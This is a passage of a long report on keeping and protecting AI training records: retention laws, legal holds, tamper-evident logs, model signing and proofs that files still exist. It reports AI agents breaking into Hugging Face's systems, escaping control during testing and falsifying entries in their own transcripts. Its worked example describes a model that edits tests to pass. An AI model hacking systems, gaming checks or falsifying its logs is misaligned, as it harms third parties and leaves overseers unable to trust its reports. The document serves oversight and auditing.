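An automatic purge can delete a record years before the retention schedule allows. The Medical College of Wisconsin already had a written rule for deleting old scratch files, but for years staff only emailed users when space ran out. Then they introduced a script that checks every file daily. A team that had relied on the old practice to keep its records in scratch storage could have lost them.

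Users also misread file dates. Pawsey's *Files in Scratch Were Deleted* explains that the usual command for listing files shows when each file was last changed, but the purge goes by when it was last opened. To prevent losses, the team should copy each daily state to the archive automatically and send an alert to someone outside the team if a copy is missing. The only copy should never be on scratch, or on the cluster's other disks unless the operator backs them up. Caltech's *Policies*, for example, warn that its cluster storage has no managed backup.

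A departing employee's folder is easier to overlook. Suppose the engineer who wrote the new grader on day 9 of reinforcement learning kept its code and test results in a personal directory, and the shared settings file contains only the path to that directory. She leaves the company in August, and an administrator closes her account and deletes her files as usual. In October, a reviewer finds every transcript and score but nothing that explains how the grader produced the scores. The training script should not start if it depends on files in a personal directory, and managers should transfer a departing employee's project files before an administrator closes the account.

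In the third failure, a checkpoint survives but nobody can load it. Large training programs split each checkpoint among the chips, so it consists of many files arranged for one cluster layout. Han and colleagues built software that can rearrange the files for a different layout, but an old training program may not have it. The Swiss team used a modified version of Nvidia's training software, and engineers wrote special chip code for one of the model's mathematical functions. Someone with only the weights would have to find or rebuild that code to run the model properly.

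The team should therefore archive the software image with the checkpoints and save one copy of the weights in a widely used format. Once a year, somebody who didn't work on the run should pick a checkpoint at random, load its weights and compare its answers with a saved sample. Retrieving 140 gigabytes from Google's archive costs about $7, and an hour on eight chips costs $55 by Red Hat's figure. Resuming training from a full state takes more chips and skill, so the team should test it while the people who wrote the code are still on staff.

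## Meeting legal duties to keep and to delete

If the developer of the example run deleted every checkpoint and transcript the day after training ended, and nobody was suing or investigating it, it would probably not break any of the main AI laws in Europe, California or New York. Those laws mostly require documents that describe training. The duties to keep the files themselves come from lawsuits and investigations, and the developer sometimes has only hours to act. Privacy law, contracts and court orders can require the developer to delete some of the same files.

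### What the AI laws require

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the example model, and for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

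| Law | Who must comply | What they must keep, and for how long | Maximum penalty | Training logs or checkpoints? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models (Article 53, Annex XI) | Companies that put a model on the EU market | Technical documentation, kept up to date; ten years for the EU representative of a foreign company | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | No |
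| AI Act, high-risk systems (Articles 12, 18 and 19) | Companies that put a system on the EU market | Technical documentation for ten years; logs of the system in use for at least six months | The same, with lower limits for small companies | Only logs of tests |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign it | Model documentation for ten years; incident records for five | None of its own | No, but samples from evaluations |
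| SB 53, as enacted in 2025 | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | The unredacted text of documents they publish with redactions, for five years | $1 million per violation, for developers with revenue above $500 million | No |
| RAISE Act | Large developers above the same computing threshold | Much the same as SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |

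Under Annex XI, the documentation of a general-purpose model must include the design of the training process and the reasons for the main choices, the origin of the data and how the developer filtered it, the computation used, and the training time. The example team could complete the last two entries with 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations and 110 days. The annex does not require the team to keep the job records that would show whether these numbers are right.

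Training the example model takes more than 10²³ operations, the European Commission's rough guide to which models count as general-purpose. It takes fewer than 10²⁵, the level above which the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" and adds duties to evaluate it and to document serious incidents. Developers of open-source models below 10²⁵ don't have to write the Annex XI documentation.

The high-risk rules, which don't apply yet, mostly require logs of a system's operation, while a reviewer of training needs records from earlier. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically while it operates. For a system that identifies people by their faces at a distance, the log must include when each use started and ended, and which database the system searched. Article 19 requires a provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. However, the technical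 documentation listed in Annex IV must include test logs, dated and signed by the people responsible, and Article 18 requires the provider to keep these for ten years.

The Code of Practice goes a little further for models with systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. A signatory's report to the EU's AI Office must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the office can ask for more. A developer that had deleted its evaluation transcripts would struggle to supply these samples. Reinforcement learning transcripts don't come from evaluations, so the Code probably doesn't cover them, even though they would explain why the example model edits tests.

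SB 53 can also create a record-keeping duty indirectly. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, and California can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework. A company that wrote "we keep reinforcement learning transcripts for five years" into its framework would make that promise enforceable, which may be why companies leave such sentences out.

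New York came closer to a real retention rule. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep records of their safety tests, detailed enough for an outsider to repeat them, for as long as they deployed a model plus five years. Later amendments brought the law close to SB 53 and seem to have removed that duty. Illinois' SB 315 instead requires outside audits from 2028. Expecting an audit gives a developer a practical reason to keep evidence, but a duty to undergo an audit is weaker than a duty to archive a run, because an auditor may accept documents instead of the archived run.

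Standards don't fill the gap either. ISO/IEC 24970, a standard on logging for AI systems, covers which events a system should log and how to structure the entries. It was a Draft International Standard in 2025, so anyone citing it in a contract should check whether a final version has replaced the draft. ISO/IEC 42001, a published standard on managing AI within an organisation, lets the organisation decide at which stages to keep event logs, provided it keeps them at least while the system is in use. A company could therefore meet that requirement without logging anything during training.

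### How a legal hold works

In the US, an organisation must stop deleting possible evidence once it can reasonably expect litigation, which may be well before anyone sues or sends a letter. The duty covers whatever is relevant to the case.

Lawyers call the loss or destruction of evidence spoliation. In US federal civil cases, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a court act on lost electronic records only if the party should have kept them, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and the information can't be recovered from another source. If the loss harmed the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the harm. The judge can tell the jury to presume that the lost records were unfavourable, or decide the case outright, only if there is proof that the party meant to deprive the other side of the evidence.

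State courts have their own rules. California's rules protect a company that lost files through routine, good-faith deletion, but only if it did not yet have a duty to preserve them. Destroying records to obstruct an investigation can also be a crime.

A clean-up script left running after an incident is therefore a legal risk as well as a technical one. A company is unlikely to receive the harshest penalty for an oversight, but it will have to explain why nobody stopped the script, and that gets harder the longer the script runs.

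### The attorneys general and OpenAI

On 3 August 2026, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the break-in at Hugging Face. The letter, which the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) published, lists eleven categories of material for OpenAI to preserve. They include everything related to the intrusion and how OpenAI discovered it, earlier intrusions by its models, its safety procedures for evaluations, and concerns raised about testing. Another category covers all material relating "in any way" to the unreleased model involved. On a plain reading, this includes the model's weights, checkpoints and training logs, which none of the laws in the table would have required OpenAI to keep.

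The letter is a request, not a court order. Its main legal effect is that OpenAI can hardly argue later that it didn't expect litigation, since the letter warned of "spoliation sanctions." But OpenAI had good reason to start a hold earlier. It announced the incident on 21 July, 13 days before the letter. If a seven-day deletion rule had been running and OpenAI had waited for the letter to suspend it, it would have lost every file the rule covered from before 27 July, including any from the attack.

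Alabama, one of the fifteen states, soon turned the request into a demand. The Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) is dated 20 August and gave OpenAI until 10 a.m. on 14 September to answer 16 requests. According to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*, six of them copy the coalition's letter almost word for word. Several of the subpoena's instructions bear directly on how a developer should keep records:

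- OpenAI must not destroy or lose anything that may be relevant, and must tell the office immediately if it does.
- For any relevant document that no longer exists, it must state who destroyed it, when, how and why.
- It must supply earlier versions of each document along with the current one.
- It must preserve documents that it withholds as legally privileged.
- Someone must swear that the search was complete and that nobody concealed or altered anything.

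The second instruction is the hardest to satisfy afterwards, because if a clean-up script deletes files without logging them, the company cannot list what it lost or explain the loss. The example team's script should record each file's name, creation date and deletion date, and the rule that applied. That log would take up very little space.

The subpoena's technical terms suit email much better than training records. By default, OpenAI must convert each document into page images the size of US letter paper, with at most 1,000 images in a folder. At about 3,000 characters a page, the example run's 2 terabytes of transcripts would fill roughly 670 million pages in 670,000 folders. Spreadsheets and databases can stay in their original form. The two sides can also agree on another format, so a developer in this position should propose one in the first week. The developer should also settle what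 "earlier versions" means for a model, because the phrase could literally cover every checkpoint. Alabama is unlikely to want them all, but the developer needs a narrower definition in writing before it deletes any.

California served its own subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving OpenAI and its models, but doesn't list the records it demands. OpenAI replied that it looked forward to providing information about the incident, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that Florida, which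 also signed the August letter, had meanwhile asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless a third party oversaw it. Delaware, which had approved OpenAI's restructuring a year earlier, has also served a subpoena, according to Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026).

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents. OpenAI disputes that it has been uncooperative. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the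 company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and published detailed technical and independent reports (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

California wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make the company give up profits, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that no court has ruled on the claims. The state's complaint about the subpoenas is that OpenAI withheld information, which is a different problem from deleting it. Keeping every record wouldn't have prevented that dispute, but if the files still exist, a judge who sides with the state can order OpenAI to produce them.

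### ChatGPT logs and deleted books

Two disputes in the copyright cases against OpenAI show that a legal hold can go wrong by keeping a great deal of private data or by starting after the data it was meant to preserve is gone.

The New York Times and other publishers argued that ChatGPT's answers might contain their articles, and that users who had asked for such answers might delete the conversations. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to keep and store separately all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI objected that this overrode its promises to users, but a district judge upheld the order in June.

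OpenAI put the data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. The order didn't affect customers whose business contracts already prevented OpenAI from storing their data. In October 2025, the court ended the duty to keep new logs, effective 26 September, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already set aside. The publishers then sought a sample, and in November Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations after removing details that identified users. The district judge upheld that order too.

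The order was very broad for the publishers' question. A random sample taken at the beginning could have shown how often ChatGPT reproduced articles, with far less intrusion. But the publishers could not have designed a fair sample without knowing what OpenAI held, and by the time the parties had agreed on one, OpenAI would have deleted a month of data. A party that can propose a well-described sample on the first day has a much better chance of avoiding a blanket order.

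The other dispute concerns two collections of books that OpenAI downloaded from Library Genesis, a pirate library, and used to train earlier models. It deleted them in 2022, before the authors sued. OpenAI first said it deleted them because it had stopped using them, and later claimed its reasons were privileged because lawyers had been involved. In November 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over internal messages about the deletion and let the authors' lawyers question its in-house lawyers. OpenAI disagreed with the ruling.

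The reasons for deleting the data matter because damages for wilful copyright infringement can reach $150,000 per work. Deleting data because it is unused is routine, but deleting it for fear of a lawsuit could suggest that the company knew it had done something wrong. If the reason was innocent, a short note written by the data team at the time, with the reason and the rule it followed, would have been useful evidence. This supports the example schedule's requirement that two people approve the deletion of training data, but the approval form also needs a line for the reason.

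### Duties to delete

By contrast, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep data that identifies people for no longer than their stated purpose requires. It sets no fixed period, so each organisation has to choose one and be able to defend it. It allows longer storage for scientific research, with safeguards. If the example run's transcripts came entirely from artificial coding tasks, they would contain little personal data. If the team had built some tasks from real customer conversations, it would need a better reason to keep those transcripts until five years after the model's retirement than the possibility that somebody might want them.

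People can also ask an organisation to erase their data, and it normally has a month to respond. The right has exceptions, including for legal claims and for duties under EU or member-state law. Duties under American law don't qualify for the second exception, so a developer that receives an American legal hold has to rely on the exception for legal claims or find another basis. Fines for breaches can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, a higher limit than the AI Act sets for poor documentation.

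Deleting the source data may not be enough to meet a legal duty to delete. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Regulators could respond to unlawful training by ordering a developer to erase the dataset or even the model.

Contracts can require earlier deletion. A licence for training data often requires the developer to delete its copies when the licence ends and certify that it has done so. If the supplier of the mathematical data in the example run ended its licence in 2027, the team would have to remove that data from the 63-terabyte archive, although a reviewer might still need it years after the model is retired. This is easiest to fix before signing, with a clause that lets the developer keep one locked copy for legal and safety investigations.

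The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has required companies to destroy models as well as data. In 2021, it settled a case accusing the photo app Everalbum of misleading users about facial recognition and keeping their photos after they closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete the photos and the facial recognition models it had built with users' data. A 2022 settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, required the company to destroy any algorithms it had built with data collected unlawfully from children.

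For the example run, the effect of an order like these would depend on when the unlawful data entered training. If the team had added it on day 12, every later checkpoint and the released model would have been trained on it, but earlier checkpoints would be clean. Restarting from the last clean checkpoint would spare the team from repeating about 12 days of training, worth roughly $4 million at the $6.90 per chip-hour used earlier. The team would therefore have a commercial reason to keep a checkpoint that might otherwise seem useful only to investigators.

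### Settling the conflicts

When one duty says keep and another says delete, developers have three main ways out, and they often need more than one.

The easiest option is to separate personal data before any conflict arises. The team can replace names and email addresses in transcripts with codes, and store the key elsewhere under a shorter retention period. Under the GDPR, coded data is still personal data while anyone can reasonably link it back to a person, so this only reduces the problem. Deleting the key also loses evidence that an investigator may need, such as the address of a real person an agent emailed during an incident.

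Another option is to keep a sealed copy. The developer removes the data from everyday use, encrypts one copy and gives a few named people access for legal purposes only. OpenAI did roughly this with the ChatGPT logs. European law has a similar measure, called restriction of processing, which lets an organisation store disputed data but do little else with it except for legal claims. The developer must not use the sealed copy for training or product work, because that would be ignoring the deletion request.

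If neither works, the developer has to ask a court to narrow or end the preservation order, or ask the agency behind a hold to agree that certain files can be deleted. Terms that require destruction often make an exception for data that must be preserved. In its $1.5 billion settlement with authors in 2025, Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated books it had downloaded, subject to any duty to preserve them for other cases. FTC orders commonly contain a similar exception for records that another law or court requires a company to keep. A developer can't use these options once it has deleted the data, so when in doubt it should seal the data until it gets an answer.

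### A hold on the example run

Suppose reinforcement learning is still under way on Tuesday 16 June 2026, day 108 of the run. At 10:00, the developer receives a letter from a state attorney general and learns for the first time that an agent from the run broke into another company's server at 14:00 on 9 June. The victim had traced the break-in.

The clean-up script deletes each hourly training state after seven days, so in four hours it will delete the state saved at the time of the break-in.

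| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The legal team receives the letter, records the time and phones the records manager |
| 10:15 | The records manager stops the scripts that delete hourly states and environment snapshots |
| 10:45 | The developer tells the cluster's operator in writing to exempt the project from its scratch purge and to keep job, network and storage logs |
| 11:30 | IT staff turn off automatic deletion in chat and email, and stop closing the accounts of people leaving the project |
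| 12:30 | The legal team sends a written hold notice to everyone who may have relevant records |
| 14:05 | The records manager checks that the state from 14:00 on 9 June is still there |
| 14:30 | Engineers start copying a day's worth of states, from 11:00 on 9 June, to separate storage |
| 19:45 | The copy finishes, and engineers record a hash of each file |
| Wednesday, 10:00 | Lawyers, engineers and safety staff go through the letter and match each request to actual files |
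| Thursday, 16:00 | The developer writes to the attorney general, confirms the hold and lists relevant records that it had already deleted |

Stopping the script comes before everything except the phone call. By 10:15, the script has deleted the hourly states from before 10:15 on 9 June, and the earliest one left is from 11:00. If the developer had waited for a 16:00 meeting to discuss the letter, it would also have lost the state from 14:00. It would still have the full states it keeps every 12 hours, but a model can change between 12:00 and 14:00, and investigators would want the exact weights the model had when it carried out the attack.

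A stopped script may start again when the server restarts, so the records manager should also remove its permission to delete these files. For the same reason, somebody checks at 14:05 that the pause has worked. On a rented cluster, the developer can't do all of this itself. The operator's purge will continue unless the operator pauses it, and it could delete network logs that may contain the best independent record of the break-in.

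The engineers copy 24 states first because copying everything would take too long. Those states total 23.5 terabytes, which take just over five hours to copy at 10 gigabits a second. The full week of hourly states is 165 terabytes and would take about 37 hours. The environment snapshots total roughly 870 terabytes so far, but they are kept for 30 days and the oldest would not expire until 29 June. The team can stop their deletion now and copy them later, starting with the episodes around the break-in.

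The hold notice should be short and specific. It should name the incident and the dates, list the kinds of records in plain language, and give one contact for questions. An engineer told to "preserve all relevant documents" won't know that the test results in her home directory count. The notice should also tell people not to tidy, rename or correct old files, and not to question the model about the incident in ways that overwrite its logs. It should go to the engineer who wrote the new grader, even though nobody yet knows whether the grader was involved in the break-in.

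A hold doesn't normally oblige the developer to stop training, though the break-in may be a good reason to. If training continues, the developer needs to save a copy of the environments or the grader before each change to them, and the hourly states will add about 23.5 terabytes a day. Running out of disk space would crash the run and could tempt somebody to delete files in a hurry, so the operator needs to find more space that week.

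Keeping every snapshot is the expensive part, at about $20,000 a month in standard storage. Archive storage is cheaper for holds longer than three months, as most are, even with the cost of reading everything back. The developer could also ask the attorney general to accept only the flagged episodes and a random sample, as long as it keeps everything until it has a written answer.

On Friday, a woman in Germany asks the developer to erase her conversations with a customer service bot, which the team had turned into training tasks. The developer can't refuse just because of the American letter. It removes her conversations from the tasks still in use and checks whether any episodes under hold came from them. If none did, it erases the data. If some did, it moves those episodes to the sealed copy, tells her it is keeping them for a legal claim, and sets a date to review that decision. A European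 lawyer should approve this, because the exception for legal claims covers what the developer needs for the case and may not cover everything an American official requests.

The hold ends only when the legal team releases it in writing, after checking that no other case requires the same files. The records manager then restores the normal schedule and deletes any files past their deletion date, beginning with the woman's conversations.

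## Protecting stored records from alteration, loss and theft

A legal hold stops the developer's scripts from deleting evidence, but mistakes, tampering and theft can still damage the archive. The developer can make these less likely and make sure that somebody outside the company would notice them.

### Who might damage the records

The most common threat is probably a careless engineer who runs a clean-up command in the wrong directory, or corrects an old entry in the change log without noting the correction. The system could prevent most of these accidents by refusing the command.

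A company facing a lawsuit or a fine has a motive to delete certain records, and its administrators have the passwords to do it. Internal permissions offer little protection because the company controls them. Ateniese, Burns and colleagues point out in *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession* that a storage provider may also hide a loss to protect its reputation, or discard files that customers rarely open to resell the space.

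An intruder may want to copy the weights or alter the logs that would show how the break-in happened. Models can also falsify records, so a transcript can be wrong even if no person has altered it. In their investigation of the Hugging Face attack, Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries, all small in scale, in about 7% of the agent transcripts they examined.

### Keeping the archive out of reach

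The cheapest defence is separation of duties, which means that the system being recorded can't write to the archive or delete anything from it. For the example run, the developer could set this up in four steps:

1. The archive gets its own accounts and administrators. Nobody stores a password or key for it on the training cluster.
2. A program on a separate machine, the collector, reads new files from the cluster every ten minutes and copies them to the archive. The cluster has no way to send files itself.
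3. The collector can add files, but it can't overwrite or delete them. The storage system locks each file until its date in the retention schedule, and after that two people still have to approve the deletion.
4. The collector computes a hash of each file as it arrives and adds the hash to a log.

Someone with access to the cluster can still alter a file in the ten minutes before the collector copies it. The collector will also copy any record that was false when it was written. Software outside the agent's environment should therefore write the agent transcripts, and the archive should hold separate evidence of the same events, such as network logs. AI agents that search the archive, as Claude did for Anthropic, should work on a read-only copy.

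On a shared university cluster, the operator can run the archive, so the training team has no control over it. An AI company with its own cluster employs both the training team and the people who run the archive. Its archive may be safe from engineers, intruders and models, but outsiders still have to trust the company unless it regularly gives them something that would reveal any later change to the records.

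### Four log entries

A hash can do this. Suppose the example team's log contains these entries for 7 June 2026, the day it switched to the new grader:

| Entry | Time | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 | Saved full training state |
| 2 | 09:10 | Changed grader from version 4 to version 5 |
| 3 | 09:20 | Resumed training |
| 4 | 12:00 | Saved full training state |

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain, in which each hash covers the new entry and the previous hash. If H is the hash function and + means joining two pieces of text:

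h₁ = H(entry 1)

h₂ = H(h₁ + entry 2)

h₃ = H(h₂ + entry 3)

h₄ = H(h₃ + entry 4)

If an engineer later changes "version 5" to "version 4" in entry 2, h₂, h₃ and h₄ all change. An auditor who wrote down the original h₄ can recompute the chain from the four entries and see that the result no longer matches. Without that copy, the auditor can't detect the change, because the engineer could have recomputed the whole chain too.

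A chain is slow to check. To test entry 2 against h₄, the auditor needs every later entry, and the example run has 10 million transcripts. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the entries in pairs:

A = H(entry 1), B = H(entry 2), C = H(entry 3), D = H(entry 4)

AB = H(A + B), CD = H(C + D)

root = H(AB + CD)

To check entry 2, the auditor asks the developer for the entry and for the hashes A and CD. The auditor then computes B from the entry, AB from A and B, and the root from AB and CD. If the result equals the root that the developer published, entry 2 was in the log in exactly that form. The auditor doesn't see the other three entries, which helps if they are confidential. With 10 million transcripts, the developer has to supply at most 24 hashes, totaling less than a kilobyte.

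The IETF, which writes technical standards for the internet, uses this design for public logs of the certificates that identify websites. Its standard also lets an auditor check that a log has only grown. If three more entries follow on the evening of 7 June, the developer supplies a single hash covering entries 5 to 7. The auditor appends that hash to the old root, hashes the result, and compares it with the new root. If they match, the developer hasn't changed, removed or reordered the first four entries.

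### What a published root proves

Suppose the developer publishes the first root at 18:00 on 7 June somewhere it can't edit afterwards, such as a newspaper or a regulator's register. To change entry 2 undetected after that, someone would have to find a different text with the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to do this for a good modern hash function. The root therefore proves that the entries existed by 18:00, but not that the grader changed at 09:10, since someone could have rewritten the entry at 17:00. Publishing a root every hour would leave less time for such changes.

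*Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) describes a system that applies this to training logs. It groups the logs into a Merkle tree and puts only the root on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers hold jointly. The root stays the same size however long the logs get. Sending the root to three organisations that don't answer to the developer would establish the date nearly as well as a blockchain does.

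The developer must give everyone the same root. The IETF warns that a dishonest log operator can show different versions of the log to different people, so a developer could give a regulator one root and an auditor another. The regulator and auditor would find out only by comparing their roots.

A Merkle tree also can't reveal an event that nobody logged. If the logging software writes an entry every ten minutes, even when nothing has happened, a reviewer can at least see when someone switched it off.

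If the developer has a duty to delete a customer's conversation, it can erase the text and keep the hash, so the auditor can still check every other entry. But someone could guess a short text and test the guess against its hash. To prevent this, the developer should add a random number to each entry before hashing it, and erase the number together with the text.

### Signing checkpoints

A hash shows that a file hasn't changed, and a digital signature also shows who vouched for it. The signer uses a private key to compute a short code from the file's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the code came from that signer and belongs to that file.

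A model consists of many files, so *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing a manifest, which lists every file and its hash. The person checking the model verifies the signature, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest. At one gigabyte a second, hashing one of the example run's full training states would take about 16 minutes, or less if the software hashes several files at once.

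CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of signed claim. An integrity claim gives the model's hash, a provenance claim describes the process and inputs that produced the model, and a property claim might give the model's score on a test. The signature proves who made the claim but not that the claim is true. Someone who discovers a false claim can stop trusting its signer.

Provenance matters more for trained models than for ordinary software. A company that loses a program's build log can in principle rebuild the program and get a new log, but *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that a second training run wouldn't reproduce the first exactly. The original record is therefore the only authoritative account of how a checkpoint was produced. Experiment trackers such as MLflow and Weights & Biases collect much of that record, including settings, references to datasets,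 and measurements. A team that uses one should still export its records to the archive regularly, because records that people can edit in the tracker are weak evidence.

CoSAI recommends signing a model at the end of training and again at publication, because an insider could alter it in between. Anyone who has a leaked signing key can sign a malicious file. Signers can limit the damage by using certificates that expire quickly, like those the Sigstore project proposes, which CoSAI calls an emerging standard.

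Companies have adopted signing mainly for finished models. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced a free tool that can sign models of any size and format. According to CoSAI, Nvidia has signed every model it has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, using the same project's format. OpenSSF, the open-source security foundation behind the format, has worked with Google's Kaggle on a prototype that signs models automatically during upload. IBM signs all the Granite 4.0 checkpoints it offers on Hugging Face.

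These signatures protect people who download a model. They don't cover the checkpoint saved before the day 12 data change in the example run, or the transcripts that show what the new grader rewarded. But the same tools could sign those files, and the collector is a good place to do it.

Research prototypes cover the training period itself. In *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), the person training a model publishes one Merkle root for the checkpoints from each epoch (one pass through the training data). An unpredictable random draw then picks a few segments of the run for a verifier to check. The trainer keeps the checkpoints for those segments and deletes the rest, which cuts checkpoint storage by a factor of 5 to 17. The largest model tested had 500,000 parameters, far smaller than a 70-billion-parameter model. The method also deletes many checkpoints that an incident investigator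 would want. The example team could publish a root every day and still follow its own retention schedule.

### Proving that a file still exists

An auditor in 2030 may want to check whether the developer still has the final weights. Asking for their hash wouldn't prove this, because the developer could have saved the hash and deleted the file. Downloading all 140 gigabytes would prove it, but would also give the auditor a copy of the model.

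*Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (2007), by Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, introduced a better method. Its steps are roughly these:

1. The file's owner divides it into blocks and uses a secret key to compute a tag for each one.
2. The storage company receives the file and the tags. The owner keeps only the key.
3. At any later time, an auditor names some blocks at random.
4. The storage company combines those blocks and their tags into one short answer.
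5. The auditor checks the answer with the key, without seeing the blocks.

In the later and fuller account by Ateniese and colleagues, the auditor's question and the storage company's answer are each slightly more than a thousand bits long, and the auditor can repeat the test as often as needed. The file can be encrypted, so the storage company doesn't need to read it.

The method assumes that whoever stores the file doesn't have the secret key. A developer that stores its own weights and also computes the tags would have the key and could fake the answers. An auditor should therefore create the key and compute the tags, working on the developer's premises so that the weights never leave.

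How many blocks should the auditor check? If a fraction *f* of the blocks is missing, one randomly chosen block is intact with probability 1 − *f*. The chance that *c* random blocks are all intact is (1 − *f*)^*c*, so:

chance of detecting the loss = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*c*

If 1% of the blocks are missing and an auditor makes 460 random checks, the chance of finding at least one missing block is 1 − 0.99⁴⁶⁰, or about 99%. This formula assumes independent draws, so the chance is slightly higher if the auditor never picks the same block twice.

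| Share of blocks missing | Chance that 460 checks find it | Checks needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost 100% | 44 |
| 1% | 99% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 37% | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 4.5% | 46,050 |

The formula doesn't include the size of the file. If the example model's weights consist of 140,000 one-megabyte blocks, the developer has to read only 460 megabytes to answer. If 0.1% of the blocks are missing, repeating the test every month with 460 new random checks would give a 99.6% chance of finding the loss within a year.

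Auditors need fewer checks if they know how the files are arranged. If one of the 90 daily training states is lost, 1.1% of the blocks are missing, and 460 random checks across all the blocks would probably find the loss. Checking one block in each state takes only 90 checks and is certain to find a state that is missing completely.

Random checks are poor at finding very small losses. If a single block of the weights is missing, 460 checks have a 0.3% chance of detecting it, and one missing block may be enough to stop the file from loading. Ateniese and colleagues solve this with an error-correcting code, which adds redundant blocks that software can use to rebuild missing ones. One code they test adds eight blocks to every hundred, so any eight blocks in a group can be lost and rebuilt. They also hide which blocks belong to the same group, because a dishonest storage company could otherwise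 destroy data by deleting only nine blocks from one group. With the groups hidden, the company would have to delete so many blocks to do lasting damage that random checks would probably detect the loss.

A proof of retrievability gives the stronger guarantee that someone could recover the whole file. *Merkle-Tree-Based Verifiable Public Data Auditing for Cloud Object Storage Using Smart Contracts* (2026) describes an early version that combined an error-correcting code with hidden test blocks. Some of a storage company's answers to an auditor's checks may fail because of a temporary fault, so *A coding theory foundation for the analysis of general unconditionally secure proof-of-retrievability* (2012) suggests a statistical test. The auditor accepts that the file is recoverable only if a company that had lost too much data for the whole file to be recovered would have less than a 5% chance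 of giving so many correct answers.

### Retired model weights

A 2026 proposal would apply these proofs to retired models, so that outsiders could check promises such as Anthropic's to preserve weights. When a developer archives a model, it would register a fingerprint of the file, then regularly publish a short proof that it still had a file matching the fingerprint. Anyone could check the proof without learning anything about the weights. Storing a model of several terabytes, with spare copies, would cost about $10,000 over thirty years, according to the proposal.

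Its author concedes a serious weakness. A developer could register a worthless file full of zeros, keep it forever, and still produce valid proofs. As a remedy, the author suggests that an outside auditor inspect the original file and certify that it is a real model.

That would help, but an auditor would also need to confirm that it is the right model, which might be difficult, according to the proposal. This is easiest at release, when the auditor can load the registered weights and compare their answers with those of the public service. Showing that an intermediate checkpoint came from the claimed training is much harder. A developer could also keep an encrypted file, lose the key, and still pass every test.

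Even with these gaps, the proposal takes few enough resources to be worth adopting for final weights. For transcripts and change logs, ordinary published roots and occasional inspections are probably enough, because an investigator will want to read those records anyway.

### Every checkpoint is something to steal

The example archive holds 150 full training states under the retention schedule. A thief needs only one of them to get the model's weights, and can copy those weights over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in less than two minutes.

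Some of these files may be more dangerous than the released model. Developers usually wait until late in training to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, so an earlier checkpoint may answer them. A stolen copy would also lack any filters built into the company's own service. A checkpoint saved during an incident may have learned to break into computers, and OpenAI encrypted the main model from the Hugging Face attack for a similar reason. A thief could continue training more easily from a full training state than from the weights alone. Transcripts can also be dangerous if they contain passwords or working attacks on software.

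Whether the evidence in checkpoints is worth the risk of theft depends on the model. If anyone can already download stronger models, a thief gains little from the example run's checkpoints, and the developer should keep them. If the model can carry out serious cyberattacks, the developer has a good argument for keeping fewer.

Deleting most of the checkpoints does little to reduce the danger if all 150 are in one archive behind the same defences, because an intruder who gets in can take the best one and gains little from the other 149. The risk depends more on how many places hold a copy and how many people can open it. A developer worried about theft should first reduce those numbers and limit how fast data can leave the archive. At 10 megabits a second, copying one set of weights would take about 31 hours, which gives security staff time to notice.

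### Keys, offline copies and escrow

The developer should encrypt every stored checkpoint with a different key, so that one key can't open them all. The developer also has to decide who holds the keys, because a single holder could steal the model, or lose a key and make that checkpoint useless.

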